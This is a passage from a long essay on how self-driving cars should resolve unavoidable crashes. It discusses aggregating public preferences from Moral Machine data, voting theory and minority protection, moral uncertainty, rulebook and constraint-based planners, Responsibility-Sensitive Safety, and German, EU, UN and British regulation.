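Even if everyone had stable, considered preferences about crashes, people would still disagree, and a car can follow only one ranking at a time. Himmelreich thinks this makes designing self-driving cars a political problem. In the Justice Everywhere interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Himmelreich compares crashes with abortion, another subject on which people hold different but reasonable views, and argues that politics exists to deal with such disagreement. As Keeling reconstructs the argument, any answer based on trolley cases rests on moral principles that many people reject, so it is unlikely to win broad acceptance. Designers therefore face a social choice, which calls for a compromise between people's values.

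Keeling agrees that the public must broadly accept the values built into a self-driving car. But people accept laws against theft and murder that rest partly on moral arguments, so a rule can rest on a moral argument and still have public support. Public acceptance is also not enough, because a rule's immorality would be a reason to reject it even if the public agreed on it. And if killing is worse than letting die, designers have some reason to make cars treat the two differently, whatever the public thinks.

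Keeling seems right that morality isn't simply a function of what people prefer, but combining preferences can still be useful. Moral arguments persuade nearly everyone that murder is wrong, but they don't produce the same agreement on how much a passenger should count against a pedestrian. A regulator still needs a number for that, and a fair way of combining people's views could supply one.

### One score from 1.3 million people

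Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a method from the Moral Machine's data. It has four steps:

1. Collect: the team took 18,254,285 choices between two crash outcomes from 1,303,778 people.
2. Learn: software estimates each person's weights for 23 features, such as the number of girls among the victims or whether the victims are passengers.
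3. Summarise: the software averages the 1.3 million sets of weights into one set.
4. Aggregate: in a crash, the car uses the averaged weights to model how society would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

The team intended the last step only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. They averaged the models for speed, since a car with a split second to act can't run 1.3 million of them.

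The averaged weights describe a single voter, so the team uses them to simulate an electorate. Each simulated voter scores every option with the averaged weights, adds a random error to each score, and ranks the options by the results. If braking scores 0.5 higher than swerving before the random errors, about 69% of the simulated voters rank braking higher.

Voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Under plurality, the option ranked first on the most ballots wins. Under the Borda count, each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. For these imaginary voters, however, the choice of rule hardly matters. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the option with the highest averaged score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up on someone's ballot.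 Plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules meet these conditions.

The proof compares rankings that differ only by swapping two options. If braking has a higher score than swerving, any ranking that puts braking above swerving is at least as common among the imaginary voters as the same ranking with the two swapped, because the random errors favour neither option. So whatever the other options are, any rule of this kind that accepts swerving must also accept braking.

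So the car never needs to hold an election. It can calculate

u(x) = w̄ · F(x)

for each option and pick the highest, where F(x) lists the option's features and w̄ contains the averaged weights. This number is also the average of all 1.3 million people's own scores for the option. Society ends up with one utility function, which adds up individual utilities as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Each option's score is fixed, so a path that the car rejects can't affect its choice among the others, as it could under limited adding.

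The theorem is less democratic than it sounds because it applies only to the imaginary voters, who share one set of values and differ by random error. Real people also differ in their values, and the third step averages out those differences before any voting.

To measure how much this matters, the team compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. So averaging loses very little relative to the individual models. But nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted, and each person's model is based on only about 14 answers. In a simulation with 20 voters and 20 features, models based on 30 answers per voter picked the right winner only 74.6% of the time.

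Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this error to cancel out in a large crowd. Their simulations support this expectation. With ten features, doubling the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%.

### A majority that goes in circles

Merging rankings is harder than this system makes it look. Suppose three people rank three manoeuvres as follows:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
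|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brake | Left | Right |
| 2 | Left | Right | Brake |
| 3 | Right | Brake | Left |

Two of the three people prefer braking to steering left, two prefer steering left to steering right, and two prefer steering right to braking. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

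The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Arrow considered rules that take any set of individual rankings and return a complete and transitive collective ranking, and set three conditions:

- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
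- No dictator: no single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

With at least two people and three options, no rule satisfies all three conditions.

The Borda count, for instance, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose three people rank braking first, steering left second and steering right third, while two others rank left first, right second and braking third. Braking gets 6 points, left gets 7 and right gets 2, so the car steers left. If a parked van blocks the way to the right, braking gets 3 points and left gets 2, so the car brakes, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether braking is better than steering left.

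Noothigattu and colleagues' system avoids Arrow's result because it uses more than rankings. It assumes that each person's scores show how far apart the options are, and that one person's points are comparable with another's. The three people in the cycle might have these scores:

| Person | Brake | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average** | **4.7** | **5.3** | **4.3** |

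The rankings are the same as before, but now steering left wins. The averages cannot form a cycle because numbers can always be put in order.

The result then depends on the assumption that a point means the same for everyone. Doubling the third person's scores changes the averages to 6.0, 5.3 and 7.7, so the car steers right, even though that person would still make the same choices, including between gambles. In the fitted models, people who answer more predictably, such as those who apply a rule without exception, get larger weights and so have more influence on the average. It's hard to see why they should. And with so few answers per person, some set of weights will correctly predict every choice that many of these people made. Making those weights larger then improves the fit further, so their size may depend largely on where the software stops.

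### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging can leave a strongly held view with little influence. Suppose everyone gives each death a cost of 1, and 90% of people see nothing wrong with steering onto the pavement to save more lives. The other 10% think a car should not endanger people who had stayed out of its way, so they add a cost of 5 for steering onto the pavement. The average extra cost is 0.5. If the car must kill either one person on the pavement or two on the road, steering onto the pavement has a cost of 1.5 and staying on the road has a cost of 2, so the car steers onto the pavement. The minority would have kept it on the road even if five people would die there. After averaging, their view changes the car's choice only when the same number of people would die either way.

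If the minority gave steering at someone on the pavement an extra penalty of 20, the average extra penalty would be 2. The car would then let two people die on the road rather than steer at one on the pavement, even though 90% of people oppose that choice. A group that expects to be outvoted therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined both honest and strategic answers. Their model has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. The arrows have the same length, so neither group can gain influence by using bigger numbers, and a wider angle between them means that the groups disagree about more crashes. The average is an arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. For a minority of 30% that answers honestly, their formulas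 give these results:

| Angle between the groups | Share of choices on which they disagree | Share of those that the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins least when the groups disagree most. Their weights then point in nearly opposite directions and largely cancel out, leaving mostly the majority's.

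Whether this is a tyranny depends on what it is compared with. If the two groups voted on each crash separately, the minority would win nothing, so it does better under averaging than under majority rule. In the Moral Machine data, however, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count in 98.2% of dilemmas. With two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so people who were outvoted almost always lost, although they were presumably not the same people each time.

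The majority does even better when groups can misreport their weights. Feffer and colleagues show that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly where it wants. If the majority is 70% of the population and the angle between the two groups' arrows is 90°, the majority only has to turn its arrow about 25° away from the minority's. The minority may exaggerate in response, and in some cases the two groups never reach a point where neither wants to change its report. When they do, the majority wins every disputed case.

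Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, since their answers did not set the weights of a real car. But if a regulator announced that a survey would determine how a national fleet behaves, carmakers and cycling groups would have an obvious reason to organise such answers.

Feffer and colleagues discuss two alternatives. The first is to pick one person at random and follow their preferences. A 30% minority would then get its way in 30% of disputed cases on average, and nobody could gain by lying. But identical crashes could end differently depending on who was picked, and that person might be a bigot. The second is to use medians, which are harder to manipulate. In the pavement example, however, the median extra cost is zero, so the 10% would have no influence. Feffer and colleagues would rather have people with opposing views deliberate than rely on a formula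 alone.

Defenders of averaging can say that it removes individual moral mistakes. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) discusses a well-known precedent, Francis Galton's 1907 finding that the average guess in a contest to guess an ox's weight was very close. The paper objects that an ox has a weight that anyone can check, while moral questions have no such answer. It also objects that an average of moral judgments often reflects the majority's view, as with hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. Someone who believes in moral facts may reject the first objection but still has to answer the second, because averaging cancels out mistakes only when they point in different directions and so doesn't remove a shared prejudice.

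In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim and colleagues also object on logical grounds that a summary of people's preferences is only a fact about people, and implies nothing about what a car ought to do without a moral premise. The premise "machines ought to reflect human preferences" would allow such a conclusion, but it would also imply that machines ought to have supported slavery in societies that condoned it.

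### Vetoes instead of averages

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* proposes protecting minorities by giving them a limited power to block options. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society can consent to; there may be several or none. Each person ranks the options and marks which are acceptable. Society should withhold consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately burdens a minority, or if there is a clearly better option.

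The rule they favour is the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and

(members of the group) / (people who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options that every member prefers to it)

Suppose 100 people are considering ten crash policies. Seventy accept policy P, while the other 30 find it unacceptable and all prefer the same seven policies to it. The left side is 30/70, or about 0.43, and the right side is 0.3, so the 30 can block P. If only five people found P unacceptable, the left side would be 5/95, or about 0.05. They couldn't block P even if they all ranked it last, because the right side would still be 0.1. Any group of more than half the population can block any policy its members all reject, because the left side is then above 1.

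This rule would protect a united minority more than averaging protected the 10% in the pavement example, and nobody would gain influence by using bigger numbers. But people could still gain by marking tolerable policies as unacceptable, and Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful.

The team tested the rule on five datasets, including one based on the Moral Machine. In 60 runs of the Moral Machine test, 137 voters with weights fitted to crash dilemmas judged 100 sampled policies. In every run, a simpler rule that gave groups vetoes in proportion to their size let through policies that fewer than half the voters accepted, while the Approval-Weighted Veto Core never did. Every run also had at least one policy that all 137 voters accepted, and a further filter for clearly better options left only policies with this unanimous support.

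The unanimity among 137 voters, striking on a subject that divides people so much, comes partly from the design of the test. The researchers inferred which policies each voter accepted from the fitted weights, for example by treating a fixed share of the voter's highest-scoring policies as acceptable, rather than asking voters directly. The method also returns a set of policies rather than a ranking, so someone still has to choose one for the car.

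### Disagreement inside one head

A single programmer can face the same problem. Someone might be 60% confident that only the number of deaths matters and 40% confident that killing a person as a means is much worse than letting one die. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. One proposal, the subject of a chapter in MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), is to maximise expected choiceworthiness:

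EC(a) = Σ c(t) · t(a)

Here t is a moral theory, c(t) is the confidence that it is correct, and t(a) is its score for act a. The formula is the same as for expected utility, with theories in place of possible outcomes. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) let c(t) be the share of people who favour a theory, so the formula becomes another way to merge a society's views.

Bhargava and Kim applied moral uncertainty to AVs in a 2017 book chapter. The appeal is easy to see, since programmers have to choose some behaviour for the car long before philosophers agree on a theory. Take Keeling's example of the motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd, and suppose again that the crowd has five people in it. The scores could be:

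| Act | Only deaths matter (60%) | Killing as a means is worse (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Accelerate into the rider | −1 | −10 | −4.6 |

The car accelerates. Multiplying all the second theory's scores by ten wouldn't change how that theory ranks any act or gamble, but it would change the totals to −23 for braking and −40.6 for accelerating, so the car would brake. The choice therefore depends on the two theories, the programmer's confidence in them, and a further decision about how a wrong on one theory compares with a wrong on the other.

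This example has a natural exchange rate between the two theories, because letting one person die can count as a loss of 1 in both. But if one theory is based only on the consequences of a crash and another only on whether the car violates someone's rights, they have no shared unit.

Very large stakes also cause a problem. Suppose the programmer is only 1% confident in the second theory, but killing as a means scores −1,000 on that theory. Accelerating then has an expected choiceworthiness of about −11, against −5 for braking, so the car brakes because of a theory that the programmer is 99% sure is false. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Szabo and Modgil acknowledge that maximising expected choiceworthiness is vulnerable to it.

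Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, take an empirical approach to moral uncertainty in AI. Data on people's choices might show how many lean towards each theory, but it's less clear how the data could provide an exchange rate between theories. A programmer could avoid needing one by giving each theory votes in proportion to their confidence in it. This method uses only the theories' rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies again, and three theories can produce the same cycle as three people.

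### Both theories prefer left, and the robot goes right

Szabo and Modgil argue that confidence in a theory should also depend on the situation. In one of their examples, survey respondents judge that an AV in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. But the real tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall instead, which might injure the passenger and would risk seriously injuring one pedestrian. With that option available, sacrificing the passenger seems to go beyond what duty requires, so the respondents' judgment may not apply. This is a reasonable concern about any system trained on choices between two options.

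Their formal result concerns weak Pareto, the condition that a unanimous preference must prevail. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital under blockade. It can save scarce insulin in the left room, which many patients may need, or an unconscious patient in the right room. Two versions of utilitarianism both score the left room higher:

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Score on act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
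| Score on two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted confidence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted confidence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | **2.2** | **2.61** |

Act utilitarianism requires calculating the consequences of every act, while the two-level version uses simple rules and requires calculation only where no rule applies. The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so it cuts its confidence in a theory to a tenth wherever the theory's score depends on such predictions. Both theories' scores for the left room depend on them, so the balance between the theories stays at 0.6 to 0.4. For the right room, the two-level theory keeps its full weight because its score relies on a simple rule to save lives. The robot therefore enters the right room, although both theories give the left room a higher score.

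Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods with two properties can violate weak Pareto in this way. First, the adjustment for context can produce any levels of confidence, with different levels for different acts. Second, whenever one theory's score for an act is higher than some theory's score for a second act, the first act wins at some levels of confidence. Maximising expected choiceworthiness has the second property.

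They see the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, so in their view the robot's choice looks odd but isn't a mistake. In this paradox, a pattern within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. For example, most of the largest departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into.

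That is hard to accept for a car, because a manufacturer would struggle to defend a manoeuvre that every theory in its software ranked below another available one. Putting the doubt into the probabilities is also a more direct way to deal with unreliable predictions. If the robot assigns a lower probability to the blockade lasting, the expected benefit of saving the insulin falls under both theories, and both may then favour the patient without any change in the robot's confidence in them. As long as each theory's weight is the same for every option, expected choiceworthiness can't violate weak Pareto, because an option that scores higher on every theory also has a higher weighted average.

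## Priority rules and legal limits instead of a single score

Averaging the scores of different people or moral theories requires an exchange rate between them. Some engineers try to avoid needing one by ranking considerations by priority, or by ruling out certain manoeuvres before the car compares the rest. Lawmakers have also restricted what crash software may take into account.

### Rulebooks

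Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. Each rule gives every possible course of events a violation score, where 0 means full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules by importance but can leave some pairs unranked.

The scores matter most when the car has to break a rule. If any speeding scored 1, slowing down wouldn't lower the score of a car that had already broken the limit, so Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still lowers the score when the car can't avoid hitting someone.

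One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some more important rule. Suppose a rulebook has three rules: don't hit pedestrians, don't endanger the occupants, and don't cross a solid line. The first two rank above the third, but neither ranks above the other. The car can brake in its lane or steer left across the line (the numbers are invented).

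| Situation | Path | Impact with pedestrian | Impact with wall | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane free | Brake | 20 km/h | none | 0 s |
| Left lane free | Steer left | none | none | 2 s |
| Wall on the left | Brake | 20 km/h | none | 0 s |
| Wall on the left | Steer left | none | 30 km/h | 1 s |

When the left lane is free, steering left is better than braking. It does worse only on the solid-line rule, and it does better on the pedestrian rule, which is more important. When there is a wall on the left, steering also does worse on the occupant rule, while braking still does worse on the pedestrian rule. No rule ranks above either of these two, so the rulebook doesn't rank one path above the other.

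Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because a regulator could set the most important priorities after a public debate and leave the details to manufacturers. They proved that adding a priority between unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a preference the rulebook already contains. Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

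But a car has to take some path, so nuTonomy's developers added priorities until no gaps remained. In the wall case, they must put either pedestrians or occupants first. If pedestrians come first, the car will hit the wall at any speed rather than bump a pedestrian at walking pace.

A rulebook also doesn't settle how to add up harms to different people. A rule based on the total energy transferred to human bodies sums that energy over everyone the car hits, so it is a small utility function at the top of the hierarchy. The designer could instead write a separate rule for each person. In Goodall's bridge example, those rules would leave all three manoeuvres unranked, because each is better than the others for someone and worse for someone else.

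### When fault comes first

Censi and colleagues also tested a rule that ranks collisions that are the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others. They fed the planner of a Renault Zoe false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The Zoe was doing 34 km/h, and the team limited its braking so that it couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When at-fault collisions ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

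At these low speeds, that seems reasonable. But the same order would make a car choose a head-on crash at 80 km/h with a wrong-way driver over scraping a parked car at 5 km/h, since only the scrape would be its fault. Putting harm above fault avoids this, but then fault matters only when two crashes are exactly equally harmful, which will almost never happen when speeds are measured continuously. A strict order of priority therefore gives fault either far too much influence or practically none, and most people would want something in between, which a weight provides.

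Large weights can imitate the strict order closely. Suppose no impact exceeds 200 km/h, and the planner adds 1,000 times the speed of an at-fault impact to the speed of a blameless one. This total agrees with the fault-first order unless two paths differ by less than 0.2 km/h in at-fault speed. In that narrow band, a large difference in the blameless impact can decide, which is probably an improvement on the original. (When scores can take any value, no finite weight reproduces the order exactly, for the reason given earlier about lexical rankings.)

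Censi and colleagues still allow weights, since designers can merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In one of their tests, the car had to change lanes near a junction, and the planner added a penalty for changing lanes late to a penalty for turning sharply. Changing the weight on turning changed the car's path.

### Costs inside hard limits

A second design gives the planner a cost function but restricts which paths it may consider. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare cost functions to moral theories that weigh consequences, and constraints to moral rules that don't bend. Their example of an ordinary cost is

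J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. The first term grows as the car strays from its intended path, and the second grows as the steering gets sharper. The planner looks for the lowest J among the paths that don't hit anyone, so a more comfortable ride can't justify a collision.

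A designer could instead include collisions in J with an enormous weight. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce rapidly changing or extreme commands. Computers also usually store only about 16 digits of a number, so if every available path has a collision cost of 10¹⁵, rounding erases a difference of 0.01 in steering cost. Within sensible limits, though, a large weight can imitate a strict priority rule. If the other costs in J never total more than 50 and the software measures collision speed in whole km/h, a weight of 51 per km/h is enough to make the planner avoid every collision it can.

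When a crash is unavoidable, no path satisfies every constraint, so the planner has no permitted path to choose. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which holds as long as some path can meet it and otherwise becomes a very large penalty. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that this brings back the weighing of consequences. A car built this way follows rules on normal trips but minimises a weighted total in an unavoidable crash.

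For that total, they propose three rules in order of priority. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist, should not collide with another vehicle unless the first rule requires it, and should not collide with any other object unless the first two require it. The software only has to classify what is in front of the car and needn't predict injuries. The car also has no duty to prevent harm in crashes that wouldn't otherwise involve it, so in Keeling's example it would brake rather than ram the skidding motorcyclist.

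Under these rules, the car would drive into a vehicle full of people at high speed rather than brush against a cyclist. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the rules won't always produce the best outcome, and suggest that society might tolerate this in rare crashes in return for cars with clear priorities. That is a fair argument for a rule that is occasionally slightly wrong, but a designer could avoid the worst cases with little difficulty by measuring impact speed.

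Hard limits can also cause trouble when nobody is in danger. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, and the two together form a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. If crossing a boundary only adds a penalty in the car's calculations, the car can pass on the left or use the hard shoulder when the way is clear. Gerdes and Thornton therefore recommend using constraints to prevent collisions and penalties to enforce most traffic laws, which human drivers also treat as flexible.

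Later work from the same group shows how to combine the two approaches with prediction. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, modelled driving up to a pedestrian crossing as a POMDP, so that the car's speed depended on the estimated probability that a pedestrian would cross. Thornton tested the speed control on a real car on a closed course.

Recent simulations don't settle whether limits or weights work better. Li and Okhrin's cap on risk, tested in 2025, beat a weighted penalty only with a special training method. In 2026, Tolksdorf and colleagues combined risk and travel efficiency in one objective. In one merging scenario, their car accelerated into a narrow gap when it estimated that other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise waited for a larger gap. A fixed minimum gap would have treated the two situations alike. However,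 the simulated drivers never reacted to the car, so the test couldn't show how real drivers would respond to it cutting in.

### Would the car be to blame?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driving-technology company Mobileye, replaces the question of how bad a crash would be with the question of who would have caused it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from a car boxed in by traffic on a motorway. Nothing it does can guarantee that nobody will hit it, so they aim for a car that never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They turn the legal duty of care into five rules:

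1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving in front of them.
3. Don't force your way through, even with the right of way.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing a different one.

For the first rule, RSS defines a safe following distance. The car behind must be able to stop in time even if the car in front brakes hard and the car behind speeds up until it reacts:

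d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration while reacting, b is its minimum braking after that, and B is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. If both cars are travelling at 72 km/h, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 metres.

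If the gap falls below that, the rear car must start braking within its reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this on a single lane will never hit the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. They argue that there would be no crashes if everyone on the road followed the full set of rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used proof-checking software to confirm the result for movement along the lane. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls safety by mathematical proof the approach's ultimate goal and treats progress towards it as a separate question.

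A proof is valuable because road tests are slow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours of driving. A car with the same rate would still have a 37% chance of driving a million hours without one. They estimate that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate a rate a thousand times lower, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

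RSS doesn't need weights because its duties don't conflict. It limits how fast the car may accelerate in response to each nearby vehicle, and the car obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if drivers also had a duty to speed up when someone approached too fast from behind, since a car might then have to brake and accelerate at once. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the result as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving plus a permission to drive assertively, and restates it in a formal logic of duties.

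The assumed numbers still involve trade-offs. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat the vehicle ahead as already stationary, and the safe distance in the example would rise from 40 to 65 metres. If the car's guaranteed braking were 6 instead of 4, the distance would fall to 22 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because extreme caution would stop traffic from flowing. Choosing a value for B therefore means deciding how much risk of a rear-end crash to accept for shorter gaps between cars, even though no exchange rate between the two appears in the software.

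Blame also gives little guidance once a crash is unavoidable. In Goodall's bridge example, the bus is in the wrong lane, so the AV isn't at fault if it brakes and they collide. The fifth rule doesn't require it to leave the bridge, since that would be another crash. Whether the AV must try to squeeze past, with a 20% chance of success, depends on what counts as being able to avoid a crash. If two manoeuvres are blameless but one would kill five people and the other would break someone's leg, the five rules don't rank them. They may also permit all three lane positions in the earlier example of cars passing cyclists, although one leads to five fewer deaths a year.

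A utility function can imitate RSS by giving 0 to every path on which the car does its duty and −1 to every other path. Because RSS determines blame partly by who failed to respond after the gap became unsafe, the outcome has to include how the crash happened as well as who was hurt. A designer could then add a small term for harm to choose among the blameless paths.

### The German code

In Germany, an ethical code and a statute limit what crash software may do. An Ethics Commission of experts appointed by the transport minister set out 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Rule 7 gives human life top priority when harm is unavoidable, and requires software to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury.

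According to rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. The commission notes that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but not necessarily culpably. Courts judge culpability afterwards, in light of the special circumstances. This is a good reason not to treat a court's leniency towards a panicking driver as permission to program the same choice. The software will still affect what the car does in such a crash, and this argument doesn't establish what it should do.

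Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, although "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

The bans on considering personal features and on sacrificing bystanders are fairly easy to apply. In Nyholm and Smids's truck example, the AV must ignore the elderly pedestrian's age. Its five passengers helped create the traffic risk and the pedestrian didn't, so the AV should stay in its lane rather than swerve onto the pavement. The bystander rule is less clear if swerving would expose the pedestrian to only a 1% risk of death.

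The ban on offsetting is harder to reconcile with the permission to reduce injuries. One possible reading is that engineers may choose software that injures fewer people overall, before anyone knows who the victims will be, but that the car may not sacrifice a particular person to save others. But the same code can do both. With the invented risks used earlier, a planner designed to minimise deaths across a fleet will drive its occupant off Goodall's bridge to spare the people on the bus.

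The worry behind the ban is constitutional. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2020) explains in *Tod durch Algorithmus* that human dignity means that nobody may be reduced to an object, a mere means or an interchangeable quantity, and that all people have equal worth. Allowing algorithms to decide who lives could appear to endorse the idea that some lives are worth more than others. Giving everyone the same weight in a utility function addresses the concern about unequal worth, but it still treats people as interchangeable quantities.

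### The German statute

The law that followed is narrower than the code. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act applies to vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires a system for avoiding accidents that:

- aims to prevent and reduce harm
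- takes into account the importance of the different legal interests at stake when it can't avoid harming one or another, with human life as the highest priority
- does not give people further weight on the basis of personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering one human life or another

Parliament passed the law on 20 May 2021. The amendments in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) left these three requirements unchanged. The detailed approval rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which lawmakers last amended in May 2026.

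The clause does not ban offsetting victims or set a rule about numbers of people. A planner that counts every life equally and minimises expected deaths appears to satisfy its wording, although under the bill's official explanation any rule for dilemmas must also respect the constitutional guarantees of dignity and life. The government preferred a general framework for programmers because it thought a list of individual dilemmas would always be incomplete.

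Taken literally, making human life the highest priority would create the problem of lexical priority, in which even a tiny risk to life outweighs any amount of other harm. But the clause applies only when the car can't avoid harm, and it doesn't define how small a risk to life would count.

Section 1e also covers a car that can get past an obstacle only by breaking a traffic rule. The car must put itself in a state of minimal risk and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The law thus lets a person, but not the software, make an exception to the rule. This procedure works when a parked van blocks the road, but a supervisor has no time to approve a manoeuvre half a second before an impact.

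The bill defined the state of minimal risk as one with the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties. Parliament added the vehicle's occupants to this definition in the final version.

### European, UN and British rules

An expert group advising the European Commission was less concerned with individual dilemmas. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash. They suggested that the behaviour may be ethical if it "emerges organically" from how the car continuously distributes risk to pursue safety and equality between categories of road users. This fits a planner like the Munich one, which spreads risk on every trip, and is compatible with a single score.

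Their other recommendations let a car use more information than the German code does. Vehicles should not discriminate against individuals or groups, but they may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same level of protection as other road users. To do that, a planner must distinguish pedestrians from other road users. The group also wanted regulators to consider when a car may break a traffic rule, since these rules are a means to safety. None of these recommendations is binding.

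UN rules mainly concern safety and control. The German bill cites a 2018 UN resolution under which driverless operation is compatible with the Vienna and Geneva road traffic conventions, as long as a person inside or outside the vehicle can deactivate the system. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system not to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. The system must also avoid a collision when it can do so safely without causing another, which is almost the same as RSS's fifth rule.

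In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Such a safety standard doesn't settle how a fleet should divide the remaining risk between cyclists and people in cars, as in the example of the lane positions.

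| Text | Weighing people against each other | Banned inputs | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission (guidance) | Forbids offsetting victims, but may allow software that reduces injuries | Personal features | Limits on weighing and on inputs |
| Section 1e, Germany (binding) | No explicit ban | Weighting by personal characteristics | Limits on inputs, with life above property |
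| Bonnefon and colleagues, EU (advice) | No ban | Discriminatory distinctions, but not the type of road user | Fair distribution of risk |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (binding where adopted) | No rule | None | Safety standard |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Great Britain (binding) | No rule | None | Safety standard |

### A blinder function?

A defender of utility functions can reply that a ban on inputs such as age still leaves a function, only one that sees less. Mathematically, this is correct. The ban requires

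u(x) = u(x′)

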